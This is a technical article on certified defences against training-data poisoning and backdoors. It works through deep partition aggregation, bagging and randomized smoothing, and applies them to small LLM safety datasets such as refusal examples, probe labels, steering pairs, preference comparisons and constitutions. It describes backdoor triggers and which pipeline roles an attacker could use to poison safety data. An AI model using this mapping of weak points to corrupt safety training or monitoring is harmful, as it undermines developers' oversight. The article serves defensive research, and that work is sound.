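# Certified defences against data poisoning for safety behaviour learned from small datasets

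## What does a poisoning certificate promise, and which safety datasets are small?

In data poisoning, an attacker alters a machine-learning model's training data to make the trained model misbehave. A certified defence is a training method with a mathematical proof that, for a given input, the model's output stays the same unless the attacker changed more than a stated number of training examples. Researchers developed most of these proofs for image classifiers trained on tens of thousands of pictures. Language models generate the text in products such as Claude and ChatGPT. Much of what makes them refuse dangerous requests, or lets their developers monitor them, comes from datasets of only a few hundred or a few thousand examples, and sometimes fewer than ten.

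The US standards agency, NIST (2025), sorts poisoning attacks by the damage they do. Some degrade a model's performance overall, and others change its behaviour on a few inputs that the attacker chooses. A backdoor is misbehaviour that appears only when the input contains a trigger. Fendley, Staley and colleagues (2025), in *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models*, mention early triggers as short as the letters "cf" and later ones that consist of a style of syntax. Poisoning certificates address only data poisoning, which Fendley and colleagues distinguish from model poisoning, in which the attacker tampers with the training procedure itself.

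Every certificate depends on a threat model, which specifies what the attacker can change, how much of it, and what the attacker knows. The proofs assume a well-informed attacker. *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* (Ghitu and Wicker, 2026) assumes an attacker who knows the model's architecture, the whole dataset, the training order and the settings. *Certified Defenses for Data Poisoning Attacks* (Steinhardt, Koh and Liang, 2017) makes a similar assumption because relying on secrecy is poor security practice and a determined attacker can often reconstruct the details.

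Papers differ more over what the attacker can change. Steinhardt and colleagues allow only additions, reasoning that editing existing records would require breaking into the system first. Levine and Feizi (2020), in *Deep Partition Aggregation*, allow insertions and deletions, and therefore any alteration. The broader assumption suits a hand-picked safety dataset, where one missing example may matter, although Fendley and colleagues note that deletion attacks remain understudied.

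The poisoning budget is the number of training examples the attacker may insert, delete or alter. Suppose a developer trains a filter on 500 prompts labelled harmful or harmless, and a user then asks how to make a nerve agent. The filter returns "harmful", and the certified method returns a certified radius of 6 for this prompt. This means an attacker could have inserted or deleted any six training examples, with any content in the inserted ones, and the trained filter would still have returned "harmful". Seven changes might or might not flip the verdict, because the radius is only a lower bound on the number an attack needs. A question about pesticide chemistry, which is closer to the boundary between harmful and harmless, might have a radius of 0.

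The developer scores the filter as a whole by running it on test prompts with known answers. If 150 out of 200 prompts get the right answer with a radius of at least 6, the certified accuracy at a budget of 6 is 75%.

Most defences against poisoning come with no such guarantee. *UTrace* (2024) calls them heuristic because they rely on assumptions about the clean data or the attack. A common heuristic defence deletes training examples that look unusual. The evidence for such a defence is that it has stopped the attacks people have tried on it. Steinhardt and colleagues consider this weak evidence because the space of possible attacks is close to limitless, so a defence that stops every known attack may still fail against a new one.

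Jia, Cao and Gong observe in *Intrinsic Certified Robustness of Bagging against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2020) that attackers who adapt to an empirical defence often break it. *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses* (2018) shows this for defences that remove suspicious training examples. A certificate, by contrast, covers every attack within the budget, including those not yet invented.

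### How papers count changes

A radius of 10 may mean different things in different papers. Levine and Feizi measure an attack by the symmetric difference between the clean and poisoned datasets, which is the number of examples that appear in only one of the two. Replacing an example, or changing only its label, counts as two because it removes the original and inserts a new example. Jia and colleagues count a replacement as one. Their measure is the size of the larger dataset minus the number of examples the two datasets share. If an attacker deletes *d* examples and inserts *i*, the symmetric difference is *d* + *i*, while Jia and colleagues' measure is the larger of *d* and *i*.

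| Change to a dataset of 1,000 examples | Symmetric difference | Count of Jia and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Insert 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Delete 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Replace or relabel 3 | 6 | 3 |
| Delete 2 and insert 5 | 7 | 5 |

A radius of 10 in symmetric difference covers ten insertions but only five replacements. If the radius counts replacements instead, 10 covers ten of them, which is a stronger guarantee. The distinction matters for preference data, where each example consists of a prompt and two answers, one marked as better. Ghitu and Wicker treat the prompt and its preference pair as a single example and measure in symmetric difference, so swapping "better" and "worse" in one comparison counts as two changes. When the attacker can change only labels, Levine and Feizi switch to counting each flipped label as one change.

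Papers also differ by one in how they state certificates. In *Run-Off Election* (2023), the guarantee holds for strictly fewer changes than the number given, whereas Levine and Feizi's holds up to and including that number. A 10 in *Run-Off Election* therefore corresponds to a certified radius of 9 in Levine and Feizi's terms. The difference matters little with 50,000 images, but it is large when the whole radius is 1 or 2.

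Some certificates limit the size of the attacker's changes rather than the number of examples changed. *Certified Robustness to Clean-Label Poisoning Using Diffusion Denoising* (2024) bounds the total change to pixel values across all the training images. Such a radius cannot be converted into a number of examples, because it allows small edits to every image but may not allow replacing one image entirely.

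### One input, or the average

The nerve-agent verdict above is a pointwise guarantee, which means it covers one input. An older kind, the distributional guarantee, covers average performance on test data. The best-known example comes from Steinhardt and colleagues (2017), who studied defenders that remove outliers and then train a simple classifier. They derived an approximate upper limit on the average test loss that any attacker could cause by adding a given fraction of poisoned data.

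Against an idealised defender who knows the true centre of each class, adding 30% poisoned data could not push test error above 7% on telling handwritten 1s from 7s, or above 10% on telling dogs from fish. Film reviews were much easier to attack, and 3% poisoned data raised the error from 12% to 23%. A realistic defender has to estimate the class centres from data that may be poisoned, and in that case 30% poisoned data raised the error on the digits to 40%.

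These limits hold only if the dataset is large enough for training error to track test error, and if removing outliers does not change the clean data much. A safety dataset of a few hundred examples may be too small to meet the first condition.

Even where the assumptions hold, average error is the wrong thing to bound for many safety purposes. A 7% limit on error still lets the attacker choose which 7%, and an attacker who wants a model to comply with a single dangerous request needs far less than that. Jia and colleagues point out that the 2017 bound cannot certify that the model predicts the same label for any particular test example.

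A pointwise certificate covers backdoors without modification. *Pre-trained Encoders in Self-Supervised Learning Improve Secure and Privacy-preserving Supervised Learning* (2022) explains how this works by treating the prompt containing the trigger as the input. If a model trained on clean data would classify that prompt correctly, and the number of poisoned examples is within the radius at that prompt, then the model trained on poisoned data also classifies it correctly. The defender does not have to guess the trigger in advance, because the system can report a radius with each answer. Ghitu and Wicker imagine an assistant for a financial worker that shows these radii next to the details of a money transfer, so that the user can check the weakly protected details by hand.

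### When the dataset may already be poisoned

Developers rarely have a dataset they know is clean. Someone may have altered data from a contractor or a public repository before the developer received it, so it is unclear how much a proof about changes to a clean dataset helps.

A certificate computed from poisoned data can cover the clean data because distance between datasets is symmetric. Call the clean dataset *D* and the received one *D′*. The developer trains a model on *D′*, runs it on an input, and obtains an output with a certified radius *r*. By the theorem, training on any dataset within *r* changes of *D′* would have led to the same output. If the attacker made at most *r* changes, *D* is one of those datasets, so training on *D* would have given that output too. The developer doesn't need to see *D* or know which examples are bad. Ghitu and Wicker stress that the family of methods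 they build on needs no clean training set.

The certificate assumes that the attacker made at most *r* changes, and the computation does not test this assumption. An attacker who wrote most of the dataset could produce a model that gives a harmful answer with a large certified radius. The proof would still be valid, because a few further changes would not alter the harmful answer. A developer therefore needs a reason from outside the data to believe that the number of changes stayed within *r*. That reason has to come from how many examples there are and who could have changed them.

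### The small datasets and who can reach them

**Steering pairs.** A steering vector is a direction that developers add to a model's activations, the numbers that pass between its layers, to strengthen or weaken a behaviour. They derive it from contrast pairs, each made up of two answers to the same prompt, one that shows the behaviour and one that doesn't. *Understanding and Mitigating Dataset Corruption in LLM Steering* (Anderson, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) used 1,000 pairs for each behaviour, such as power-seeking or survival instinct, and trained on 800 of them. *Activation Steering for Synthetic Data Generation* (2026) estimated its vectors from 128 pairs. At the upper end, *Disentangling Steering Vectors* (2026) sampled 8,192 prompt–response pairs from each of its datasets and trained on 80% of those pairs.

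A model often writes this data. *Persona Matters* (2026), which studies traits relevant to teaching, started from 20 questions and five wordings of each instruction. One language model wrote the answers, and another, GPT-4.1-mini, scored them to decide which to keep. Whoever controls either model can influence every pair. An outsider who rewrites only one of an instruction's five wordings could affect about a fifth of the answers to that instruction, if the wordings are used equally, and that one edit would count as many changes against a budget measured in answers. Anderson and colleagues note that developers have not always reviewed or protected steering datasets carefully.

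**Probe labels.** A probe is a small classifier that reads a model's activations to detect properties such as dishonesty. Real cases of a model misbehaving are scarce, so Tyagi and Heimersheim (2026), in *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, trained probes on one to ten positive examples, with 1,750 negative examples for spam detection and 340 for honesty. With only three positives, altering one changes a third of the class. They also had a model write extra positives from the real spam examples. Doubling the number of positives this way helped, but if an original is poisoned, the examples written from it can be poisoned too.

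Probe datasets can be large. In *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes*, Wu and Wei (2026) built six with up to a million labels each, partly because on many public safety datasets a probe comes close to its ceiling with 32 labels. Small sets remain attractive for the same reason. On the harder task of judging whether statements are true, a model with half a billion parameters needed about 8,200 labels to get halfway from chance to its best achievable error, and one with 72 billion needed about 240. If that pattern continues, small probe sets will become more useful as models grow. For their examples of harm, Wu and Wei drew requests from 31 public datasets and had Claude rewrite them, so an attacker could try to poison the data through any of the upstream publishers or through the rewriting model.

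**Refusal examples** teach a model to decline harmful requests. In *STAR-1*, Wang, Tu and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned reasoning models on 1,000 such examples and raised safety scores by an average of 40% across four benchmarks. *Refusal Falls off a Cliff* (2025) reports that 700 selected examples worked about as well as the full 40,000. *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) still used STAR-1 and two similar curated sets.

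The 1,000 examples in STAR-1 were filtered from about 530,000 harmful instructions from 18 sources. Removing duplicates left 40,961. DeepSeek-R1 wrote the reasoning and answers, GPT-4o scored them, and only 2,368 got full marks. A last step cut these to 1,000 while keeping the categories and sources balanced. Because that step depends on the make-up of the whole pool, changing one example earlier in the process could alter which others survive. A certificate for the final dataset counts changes to those 1,000 examples, so an attacker who makes one earlier change may cause several that count.

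**Preference comparisons.** A reward model learns to score answers from comparisons between them. These datasets are larger. Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) released 40,476 comparisons in *HelpSteer3-Preference*, up from 9,125 in the preceding version. They filtered out potentially unsafe prompts from this general-purpose data, so its size is a guide to reward-model data in general rather than to safety comparisons.

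More than 6,400 annotators took part, with three to five judging each comparison and each person judging roughly 20 to 30 on average. An annotator acting alone would find it hard to reverse a verdict, because the pipeline averages the three judgements that agree most. However, any annotator can delete a comparison by voting "neither response is valid". The contractors could affect far more of the data. One company, Scale AI, recruited and managed the annotators for about 80% of the comparisons. An employee with write access to the finished file could change all of it, so that role sets no useful limit on the poisoning budget.

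A constitution is a written set of principles from which developers derive training data or judgements. Anthropic's *Claude’s Constitution* describes itself as the "final authority" on the company's vision for its Claude models. It has 84 pages according to *‘I Don’t Think Morality Is Objective’* (Sibarium, 2026) and more than 35,000 tokens, or word fragments, according to *Claude's new constitution* (Willison, 2026). Many people inside and outside the company contributed to it, as did several Claude models, so both insiders and the models that generate training data could have altered it. *Anthropic Publishes New Claude AI Constitution* (Azar, 2026) reports that Anthropic uses the text directly in training, to produce synthetic data and to rank responses. An edit to one clause could therefore affect every example and ranking that the clause influences, and it is unclear under either way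 of counting changes whether that is one change or thousands.

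## How does training on separate parts of the data and voting yield a guarantee?

Deep Partition Aggregation, Levine and Feizi's method, limits the damage from a poisoned example by keeping it out of most of the training. The developer divides the dataset into separate parts called shards, trains one model on each, and takes the class that gets the most votes as the answer. A poisoned example enters only one shard, so it can corrupt only one vote. The proof relies on little else, and it works for any kind of model, including neural networks too complicated to analyse mathematically.

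The developer first needs a hash function, which is a fixed rule for turning an example's content into a number. The remainder after dividing that number by the number of shards determines the example's shard. For images, Levine and Feizi added up the pixel values. The rule must depend only on the example itself. If the developer assigned examples to shards in rotation, an attacker who inserted one at the front would move every later example into a different shard and could affect all the models at once.

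Training must also be deterministic, so that the same shard always produces the same model. Neural network training usually involves random choices and depends on the order of the examples. Levine and Feizi therefore sort each shard and fix the random seed before they train on it. At test time, every shard model classifies the input, and the class with the most votes wins. Ties go to the class with the lower number.

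### From one vote to a radius

If an attacker inserts or deletes one example, the other shards stay the same, so they produce the same models and the same votes. The model trained on the affected shard could now vote for any class. In the worst case, its vote moves from the winning class to the closest rival, so the winner loses one vote, the rival gains one, and the lead shrinks by two. Since *r* changes affect at most *r* shards, they shrink the lead by at most 2*r*.

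The certified radius is therefore half the lead, rounded down. If the tie rule favours the rival, the developer subtracts one from the lead before halving it. With more than two classes, the developer repeats the calculation for each rival and takes the smallest result.

Suppose a developer splits the 500 training prompts for the previous section's filter into 20 shards of about 25 and trains a model on each. If the models vote 15 to 5 that a request is harmful, five poisoned examples in five different shards could bring the vote to 10 to 10. The radius is 5 if ties count as "harmful", because the verdict stays the same, and 4 if they count as "harmless", because the fifth change flips it. A developer who worries most about missed dangers would choose the first rule. The nerve-agent prompt's radius of 6 would require a vote of at least 16 to 4.

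The proof allows for an attacker who can choose which shard each poisoned example enters. Two poisoned examples in the same shard can still change only one vote. An edit counts as two changes because it can remove an example from one shard and put the new version in another. The radius is at most half the number of shards, so even a unanimous vote of 20 models gives a radius of only 10. This becomes a serious limit when the dataset is small.

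The guarantee fails if anything computed from the whole dataset influences every shard model. Levine and Feizi found a minor case of this in the image-training code they built on, which rescaled images with constants taken from the full training set even when it trained on a small subset. They fixed this by recomputing the constants for each shard. Safety data may have more serious cases, such as the balancing step that helped select STAR-1's refusal examples from a larger pool.

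### Why digits were easier to protect than photographs

Levine and Feizi tested the method in 2020 on handwritten digits (MNIST), German road signs (GTSRB) and small photographs of ten kinds of object (CIFAR-10). In the table, the median radius is the largest number of insertions or deletions at which the method certified correct answers for at least half of the test images.

| Dataset | Shards | Images per shard | Accuracy of one shard model | Accuracy of the vote | Median radius |
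|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1,200 | 50 | 77.0% | 95.9% | 448 |
| MNIST | 3,000 | 20 | 49.5% | 93.4% | 509 |
| GTSRB | 50 | 784 | 73.9% | 89.2% | 20 |
| GTSRB | 100 | 392 | 35.6% | 55.9% | 4 |
| CIFAR-10 | 50 | 1,000 | 56.4% | 70.2% | 9 |
| CIFAR-10 | 250 | 200 | 35.2% | 55.7% | 5 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1,000 | 50 | 23.2% | 44.5% | none |

The best median radius was over 500 on MNIST and only nine on CIFAR-10, mainly because digits take far less data to learn. A model trained on 20 images of digits gets about half of the test images right, and the wrong votes are spread over nine other digits, so a vote of 3,000 such models is right 93% of the time. A model trained on 50 photographs is right only 23% of the time, and a vote of 1,000 such models is wrong more often than right. For photographs, the developer has to use fewer, larger shards, and 50 shards can never give a radius above 25.

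Voting helps a safety filter less than it helps a classifier with many possible answers, because a filter often has only two. Every wrong vote goes to the same wrong answer, so a shard model that is right half the time adds nothing, on average, to the correct answer's lead.

### When the attacker can change only labels

Sometimes an attacker can alter labels but not examples, as when a developer writes all the prompts in-house and pays contractors to mark them as harmful or harmless. Levine and Feizi designed a variant for this situation, in which each shard model can learn from every example in the dataset but sees labels only for its own shard.

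Trusting the unlabelled data makes the shard models much more accurate. On CIFAR-10, a network learned general visual features from all the photographs, and each shard model fitted only a linear classifier to those features. With 1,000 shards of 50 labels each, this raised a shard model's accuracy from 23% to 76%. The median radius reached 392 label flips, compared with 175 for the best earlier certificate. The developer can also assign examples to shards without looking at their labels, so that a flipped label stays in its shard and affects only one vote.

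Levine and Feizi took this idea to its extreme by training a classifier to tell handwritten 1s from 7s with only one label in each shard. They first sorted the unlabelled images into two clusters, so the 13,007 labels were needed only to decide which cluster was which digit. The method classified 95.5% of test images correctly, and all of those answers would stay correct even if an attacker flipped 5,952 labels, or 46% of the total. For a safety dataset, a pretrained language model could serve the same purpose as the clustering if its activations already separate harmful requests from harmless ones and nobody has poisoned the model.

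Where the features are less helpful, a shortage of labels can make the vote much less accurate. Gosch, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Certifying Graph Neural Networks Against Label and Structure Poisoning*, sorted research papers in a citation network into seven classes. With 281 shards, each model had an average of only four labels. Even with 80 shards, the vote was right only about 40% of the time, compared with 79% for a single model trained on all the labels.

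To remedy this, they created extra labels inside each shard. They spread the shard's few labels along the citation links, since linked papers usually belong to the same class. They then trained a model on these labels and added its most confident predictions to them. This brought accuracy back to around 80%. The guarantee still holds because the extra labels in a shard come only from that shard's own labels and from data the attacker cannot change, so a poisoned label still affects only one vote.

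The technique relies heavily on the links, and Gosch and colleagues say it is of limited use where neighbours tend to differ. Prompts in a safety dataset have no such links, so a developer would need another trusted measure of similarity. Their more general version of the theorem may be easier to apply. It applies to a dataset with a trusted part, which every shard model can use in full, and an exposed part, which the developer splits into shards. A team could treat the examples it wrote itself as trusted and split only those it bought.

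### Getting more from the same data

The basic proof assumes that every poisoned example reduces the winner's lead by two votes. Wang, Levine and Feizi (2022) weakened this assumption in *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation*. They split the data into many small buckets and send copies of each bucket to several models in a fixed pattern. In one of their CIFAR-10 tests, they trained 1,600 models instead of 50. Each model still learned from a fiftieth of the data, but each example reached 32 models.

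When the shards are separate, an attacker can choose to target only the models that vote for the winner. Under Finite Aggregation, each poisoned example affects a fixed group of models, and some of them may already vote for the rival. Suppose a bucket feeds four models, three voting for the winner and one for the rival. Making all four vote for the rival cuts the lead by six votes. If the attacker could choose four models separately, all four could be ones that vote for the winner, and switching them would cut the lead by eight. The certificate adds up the reductions from the worst buckets the attacker could pick.

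This raised certified accuracy by up to 3.1 percentage points on MNIST, 3.9 on CIFAR-10 and 4.8 on road signs, with almost no change in accuracy on clean data. These are modest gains for so much extra training. With the 1,600 models, the radius grew for 38% of the CIFAR-10 test images, by an average of 1.2.

*Run-Off Election* achieves similar gains without training additional models. In an ordinary vote, models that choose a third or fourth class don't help protect the winner. The run-off method adds a second round between the two classes with the most votes, in which every model votes for the one it scored higher.

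Suppose 20 shard models split 9, 6 and 5 among three classes, and the tie rule favours the first. In an ordinary vote, the first class leads by 3, which gives a radius of 1. In a run-off between the top two, if the five models that chose the third class all prefer the first to the second, the first wins 14 to 6, and reversing that result would take five changes. But an attacker could knock the first class out before the run-off with only three changes, by making the first-round count 6, 7 and 7. If the models that chose the second class also prefer the first to the third, no attack can succeed with fewer than three changes, so the radius is 2. The certificate has to check each such route and use the one that needs the fewest changes.

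On CIFAR-10 with 250 shards, the models for the run-off took about 3 hours to train, while Finite Aggregation took 47.3 hours because it used 16 times as many models. With 50 shards and a budget of at least 15 changes, the run-off certified more images than Finite Aggregation did with 32 times the training. Accuracy on clean data fell slightly because the second round includes models that have little information about the two finalists. The run-off doesn't help a filter that only outputs "harmful" or "harmless", since the first round already compares just two classes.

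Extra computing can also improve each shard model. *Run-Off Election* tests training several models on the same shard with different random seeds and averaging their scores. With 50 shards and 16 models per shard, combining this with the run-off certified 27.5% of CIFAR-10 images at a budget of 20, compared with 19.9% for Finite Aggregation with the same number of models. The run-off adds at most 3.7 points on CIFAR-10, so at least half of that 7.6-point gain came from the better shard models.

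### One attack against many inputs

The certified accuracies above give the attacker an unrealistic advantage. They are calculated for each input separately, as if the attacker could use the whole budget on one input and then start again with a clean dataset for the next. A real attacker poisons the data once, and the same poisoned examples have to work against every input. Wang and colleagues give an example with two test inputs and a budget that is enough to flip either answer but not both. The certified accuracy is 0%, although at least one of the two answers will always stay the same.

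Chen, Li and colleagues (2022), in *On Collective Robustness of Bagging Against Data Poisoning*, calculate a guarantee for the whole test set. They record how every model votes on every test input, then search for the attack that changes the most answers within the attacker's budget. On large test sets this search takes too long, so they search separately for small groups of inputs and add up the results. The total overestimates the damage, so the guarantee remains valid.

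Chen and colleagues worked with bagging, an older technique that trains each model on a random sample of the data. Some examples end up in many samples by chance, and an attacker who poisons those can reach half the models with few changes. On CIFAR-10 with 50 models, five insertions or deletions left ordinary bagging with no guarantee. Their method, "hash bagging", replaces the random draw with hash functions, which strictly limit how many models each example can reach. It classified 5,864 of the 10,000 test images correctly with a guarantee against the same number of changes. Calculating the guarantee for the whole test set at once raised the figure to 6,147.

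Hash bagging lets the developer freely choose the number of models and the size of their samples, but the guarantees were strongest when the samples covered the dataset exactly once, the arrangement Levine and Feizi started with. Ghitu and Wicker derive a similar collective certificate in their work on voting over generated text.

The pointwise radius is still the relevant guarantee against an attack on a single dangerous request. The collective figure is better for estimating how many harmful requests a filter would catch after an attack.

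### What the extra models cost

Wang and Feizi (2023), in *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks*, tested the basic method on a reduced-resolution version of ImageNet, with 1.28 million images in 1,000 classes. Each model is trained on less data and can therefore be smaller, so they divided the width of its layers by the square root of the number of models. Training sixteen small models took 2.9 hours in total, compared with 5.3 hours for one large model. Classifying 50,000 images took longer, 78 seconds instead of 14, because all sixteen models have to process every input.

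The loss of accuracy was much more serious. The single model was right 52.5% of the time, compared with 35.9% for three shards and 18.3% for sixteen. Three shards can certify at most one change, so the developer would give up almost 17 points of accuracy for protection against one poisoned image in 1.28 million. The loss was smaller on an easier task that allowed 100 guesses at the right class, where sixteen shards lowered accuracy from 97.0% to 83.2%.

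Wang and Feizi suggest a rule of thumb for choosing the number of shards: divide the dataset's size by the number of examples one model needs to reach the target accuracy. A developer can estimate how many examples a model needs by training one on a small fraction of the data. On many public safety datasets, 32 labels were nearly enough for Wu and Wei's probes. At 32 labels per model, a dataset of 1,000 labels would support about 31 shards and a radius of up to 15. If a harder task needed 250 labels per model, the same dataset would support four shards and a radius of at most 2.

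Splitting the data can also stop attacks larger than the certificate covers, though not reliably. Wang and Feizi planted a backdoor by adding a black square to some training images and relabelling them all as one class. With 32 poisoned images and a large square, the attack succeeded 70% of the time against the single model but 23% of the time against sixteen shards, even though sixteen shards can certify at most eight changes. Each shard model was trained on only about two of the poisoned images, which is often too few to learn the trigger. With 384 poisoned images, the attack succeeded about 97% of the time even against sixteen shards.

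### Whether to split at all

All the certificates described so far assume that one poisoned example gives the attacker full control of a shard model. This is often too pessimistic, since it may take dozens of flipped labels to change the answer of a model trained on 5,000. Mohgaonkar, Gosch and colleagues (2026) drop this assumption for label flips in *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning*. For each shard model, they calculate how many flips it would take to move its vote to each other class. They then find the fewest flips across all shards that would change the overall result.

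In the 15-to-5 vote, with ties going to the winner, the attacker has to change six models' votes. If each change takes at least three flips, the attack needs at least 18, and the radius rises from 5 to 17.

With this method, a few large shards can do better than many small ones. On CIFAR-10, one type of model had a median radius of 219 flips with 10 shards and 173 with 1,000. On MNIST, the median was 356 flips with 12 shards and 82 with 1,200. These medians cover only the images that the vote classified correctly. In several tests, a single model trained on all the data had higher certified accuracy than any vote among models of the same type, which led Mohgaonkar and colleagues to ask whether splitting the data helps at all.

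The 219 flips on CIFAR-10 are well below the 392 that Levine and Feizi certified in 2020 with 1,000 shards and a different classifier on the same kind of pretrained features. The finding is still encouraging for small datasets, because they cannot support many shards. However, it applies only to label flips, and the calculation for each shard model is exact only for infinitely wide neural networks. For networks of ordinary width, Mohgaonkar and colleagues had to use an existing method that bounds how far flipped labels can move a model's parameters, and those bounds are much looser.

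## How does adding randomness to training yield a guarantee?

Partition aggregation limits how many models a poisoned example can affect, while randomized smoothing limits how much the example can change the probability of each answer. The developer randomly perturbs the training set, trains a model on the result, and records the model's answer to a given question. After repeating this many times, the developer takes the most frequent answer as the output.

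Researchers first used randomized smoothing to defend against altered inputs, by adding random noise to the picture being classified. *Certified Robustness to Label-Flipping Attacks via Randomized Smoothing* (Rosenfeld, Winston and colleagues, 2020) pointed out that the proof works for any function with a yes-or-no output. The function can therefore take a training set and a test input, train a classifier on the set, and return the classifier's answer for that input. The developer can then add the noise to the training set.

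The guarantee comes from the overlap between two probability distributions. Randomising the clean dataset gives one distribution over possible training sets, and randomising the poisoned dataset gives another. If the datasets differ in only a few examples and the noise is strong enough, the two distributions are nearly the same. Their total variation distance, *t*, is the largest difference between the probabilities they assign to the same event.

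"The trained model answers 'harmful'" is one such event. Poisoning can therefore lower the probability of the winning answer by at most *t* and raise the probability of any other answer by at most *t*. The winning answer stays the same if its lead exceeds 2*t*. As with voting over shards, the argument works for any type of model. More noise makes *t* smaller, but it also makes the models less accurate, which reduces the lead.

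### Random bags

Jia and colleagues train each model on a bag of *k* examples drawn at random, with replacement, from a dataset of *n*. If the attacker replaces *r* examples, a bag contains none of them with probability (1 − *r*/*n*)^*k*. Such a bag is equally likely under the clean and the poisoned dataset, so *t* is at most 1 − (1 − *r*/*n*)^*k*.

Suppose an attacker has replaced 10 of 1,000 examples and each bag holds 50. Each draw has a 99% chance of being clean, so the chance that a whole bag is clean is 0.99^50, or about 0.61. The proof assumes that the attacker controls every model trained on the other 39.5% of bags. The winning answer therefore needs a lead of more than 79 percentage points, so almost 90% of the models must agree in a filter with two possible answers. One poisoned example in a dataset of 100 gives the same figure, because only the poisoned share of the dataset matters.

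When all the models agree, the lead is 1 and *t* must be below one half, which limits the radius to about 0.69 × *n*/*k* replacements. With bags of 50, the limit is 13 replacements in a dataset of 1,000 and one in a dataset of 100. Jia and colleagues proved that no method can certify a larger radius than their formula gives without using some knowledge of the learning algorithm.

Splitting the same 1,000 examples into 20 shards of 50 gives a radius of at most 10 insertions, whereas bagging can reach 13. Ten poisoned examples can each enter a different shard and corrupt half the models. Some random bags contain two or more of the ten, so the poison affects fewer models. Bagging has a larger advantage against replacements, since one replacement can affect two shards.

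Jia and colleagues trained 1,000 models, each on a bag of 100 images drawn from MNIST's 60,000 training images of handwritten digits. Certified accuracy was 91.1% against 100 changes of any kind. For telling only 1s from 7s, bags of 50 gave a certified accuracy of 96.95% against 50 changes to 13,007 images. Larger bags made the models more accurate on clean data, but certified accuracy fell faster as the number of allowed changes grew. Attacks that only delete examples were the easiest to certify against.

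For the harder CIFAR-10 photographs, they trained the models on features from a network pre-trained on another image collection. This raised certified accuracy significantly, but the guarantee assumes that nobody had poisoned that network.

### How many models, and how much confidence

Calculating the exact probability of an answer would require training a model on every possible bag, and there are 10^150 ways to draw 50 examples from 1,000. The developer instead trains a manageable number of models and uses their votes to calculate a lower limit on the winning answer's probability. The limit holds with a chosen level of confidence, usually 99.9%.

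The table applies Jia and colleagues' formulas to a single prompt with two possible answers, assuming every model gives the same answer. The dataset has 1,000 examples, and each bag holds 50.

| Models trained | Lower limit on the winner's probability | Certified replacements |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.684 | 4 |
| 100 | 0.927 | 11 |
| 1,000 | 0.992 | 13 |
| No limit | 1 | 13 |

With 20 models, even a unanimous vote is weak evidence about all the bags the developer could have drawn. A thousand models are enough to reach the maximum here, though a closer vote would need more to estimate the lead precisely. Training a thousand linear probes on stored activations takes little compute. Fine-tuning a language model a thousand times takes far more, and each prompt then has to go through every copy.

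The remaining 0.1% allows for the chance that the random draw of bags is unrepresentative. If the developer repeated the whole procedure many times with fresh bags, at most one run in a thousand would produce a false certificate. Jia and colleagues applied this limit to all 10,000 test images together by dividing the 0.1% among them. The division reduces the radius only slightly. In the table's example, splitting the 0.1% among a million prompts would lower the radius with 1,000 models from 13 to 12.

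The 99.9% confidence level applies to prompts chosen without knowledge of the trained models. A user who can keep rephrasing a request may find a wording on which these particular models vote unusually, and the guarantee has to cover each attempt as a separate prompt. The 99.9% also doesn't measure how likely it is that the attacker stayed within the budget.

Chen and colleagues avoid sampling error by certifying the particular bags the developer drew, but an attacker can then target examples that appear in many of them.

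### Random labels

When the attacker can change only labels, the developer needs to randomise only labels. Rosenfeld and colleagues flip each training label with probability *q*. If the winning answer has probability *p*, it is safe from any *r* label flips that satisfy

*r* ≤ ln(4*p*(1 − *p*)) / [2(1 − 2*q*) ln(*q*/(1 − *q*))].

With *q* = 0.3 and *p* = 0.99, the right-hand side is 4.8, so the radius is 4 flips. A slower calculation certifies about twice as many.

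Estimating *p* would normally require training many classifiers on randomly flipped labels. Rosenfeld and colleagues avoided this by using least squares to fit a linear classifier to fixed features. Its output is a weighted sum of the training labels, and the weights depend only on the features. Given these weights, a standard inequality for sums of random terms bounds the probability that random flips push the sum across the decision threshold. This requires no sampled models, and the certificate holds with certainty.

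They tested the method on 1,800 photographs of dogs and fish. The features came from a network trained on other ImageNet pictures, with all the dogs and fish removed. Without a defence, an attacker could change the answer on more than 99% of the test images, flipping at most 23 training labels for each image. The smoothed classifier had a certified accuracy of 81.3% against 23 flips. Its certified accuracy stayed above 50% until the attacker could flip more than 5% of the labels, or about 90.

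This test used so little noise (*q* = 0.0001) that a random draw leaves all 1,800 labels unchanged about five times in six. At this level, the formula can certify 23 flips only if the losing answer has a probability below 10^−184. Nobody could show that a probability is this low by training models and counting votes, but a mathematical bound could.

A linear probe on a language model's activations has the same form, so this approach could protect probe labels if the prompts and the language model are clean. It does not protect against an attacker who can also rewrite the prompts, because that would change the weights too.

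### Noise on the examples themselves

Many backdoor attacks make small changes to training images, such as adding a faint pattern. RAB, a method by Weber, Xu and colleagues (2023), adds Gaussian noise to every pixel of every training image to make such changes hard to detect. Its certificate covers attacks up to a limit on the total size of the changes, measured as the square root of the sum of the squared changes to pixel values. If the noise has standard deviation σ and the winning answer has probability 0.99, the limit is 2.33σ.

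An attacker who changes *m* images by a distance *d* each makes a total change of *d*√*m*. When σ is 0.5, the certificate covers five images if *d* is 0.5, but only one if *d* is 1. It does not cover an attacker who can replace images entirely, because two MNIST images can be up to 28 apart on this scale. Covering more poisoned images requires adding more noise to the whole dataset, which soon makes the models useless.

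BagFlip, by Zhang, Albarghouthi and D'Antoni (2022), combines noise with random bags. After drawing a bag, the developer changes some of its features and labels to random values. The attacker can alter up to a set number of features in each poisoned example. The guarantee for plain bagging assumes that one poisoned example in a bag gives the attacker full control of the model trained on it. But BagFlip's random changes may hide the attacker's changes, so a bag with a poisoned example can still contribute to the guarantee.

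BagFlip adds noise to features with discrete values, such as black or white pixels. Words are also discrete, so this noise might help defend against an attacker who swaps a few words in existing prompts. It would add little protection against one who writes whole training examples from scratch.

### A common framework for several kinds of noise

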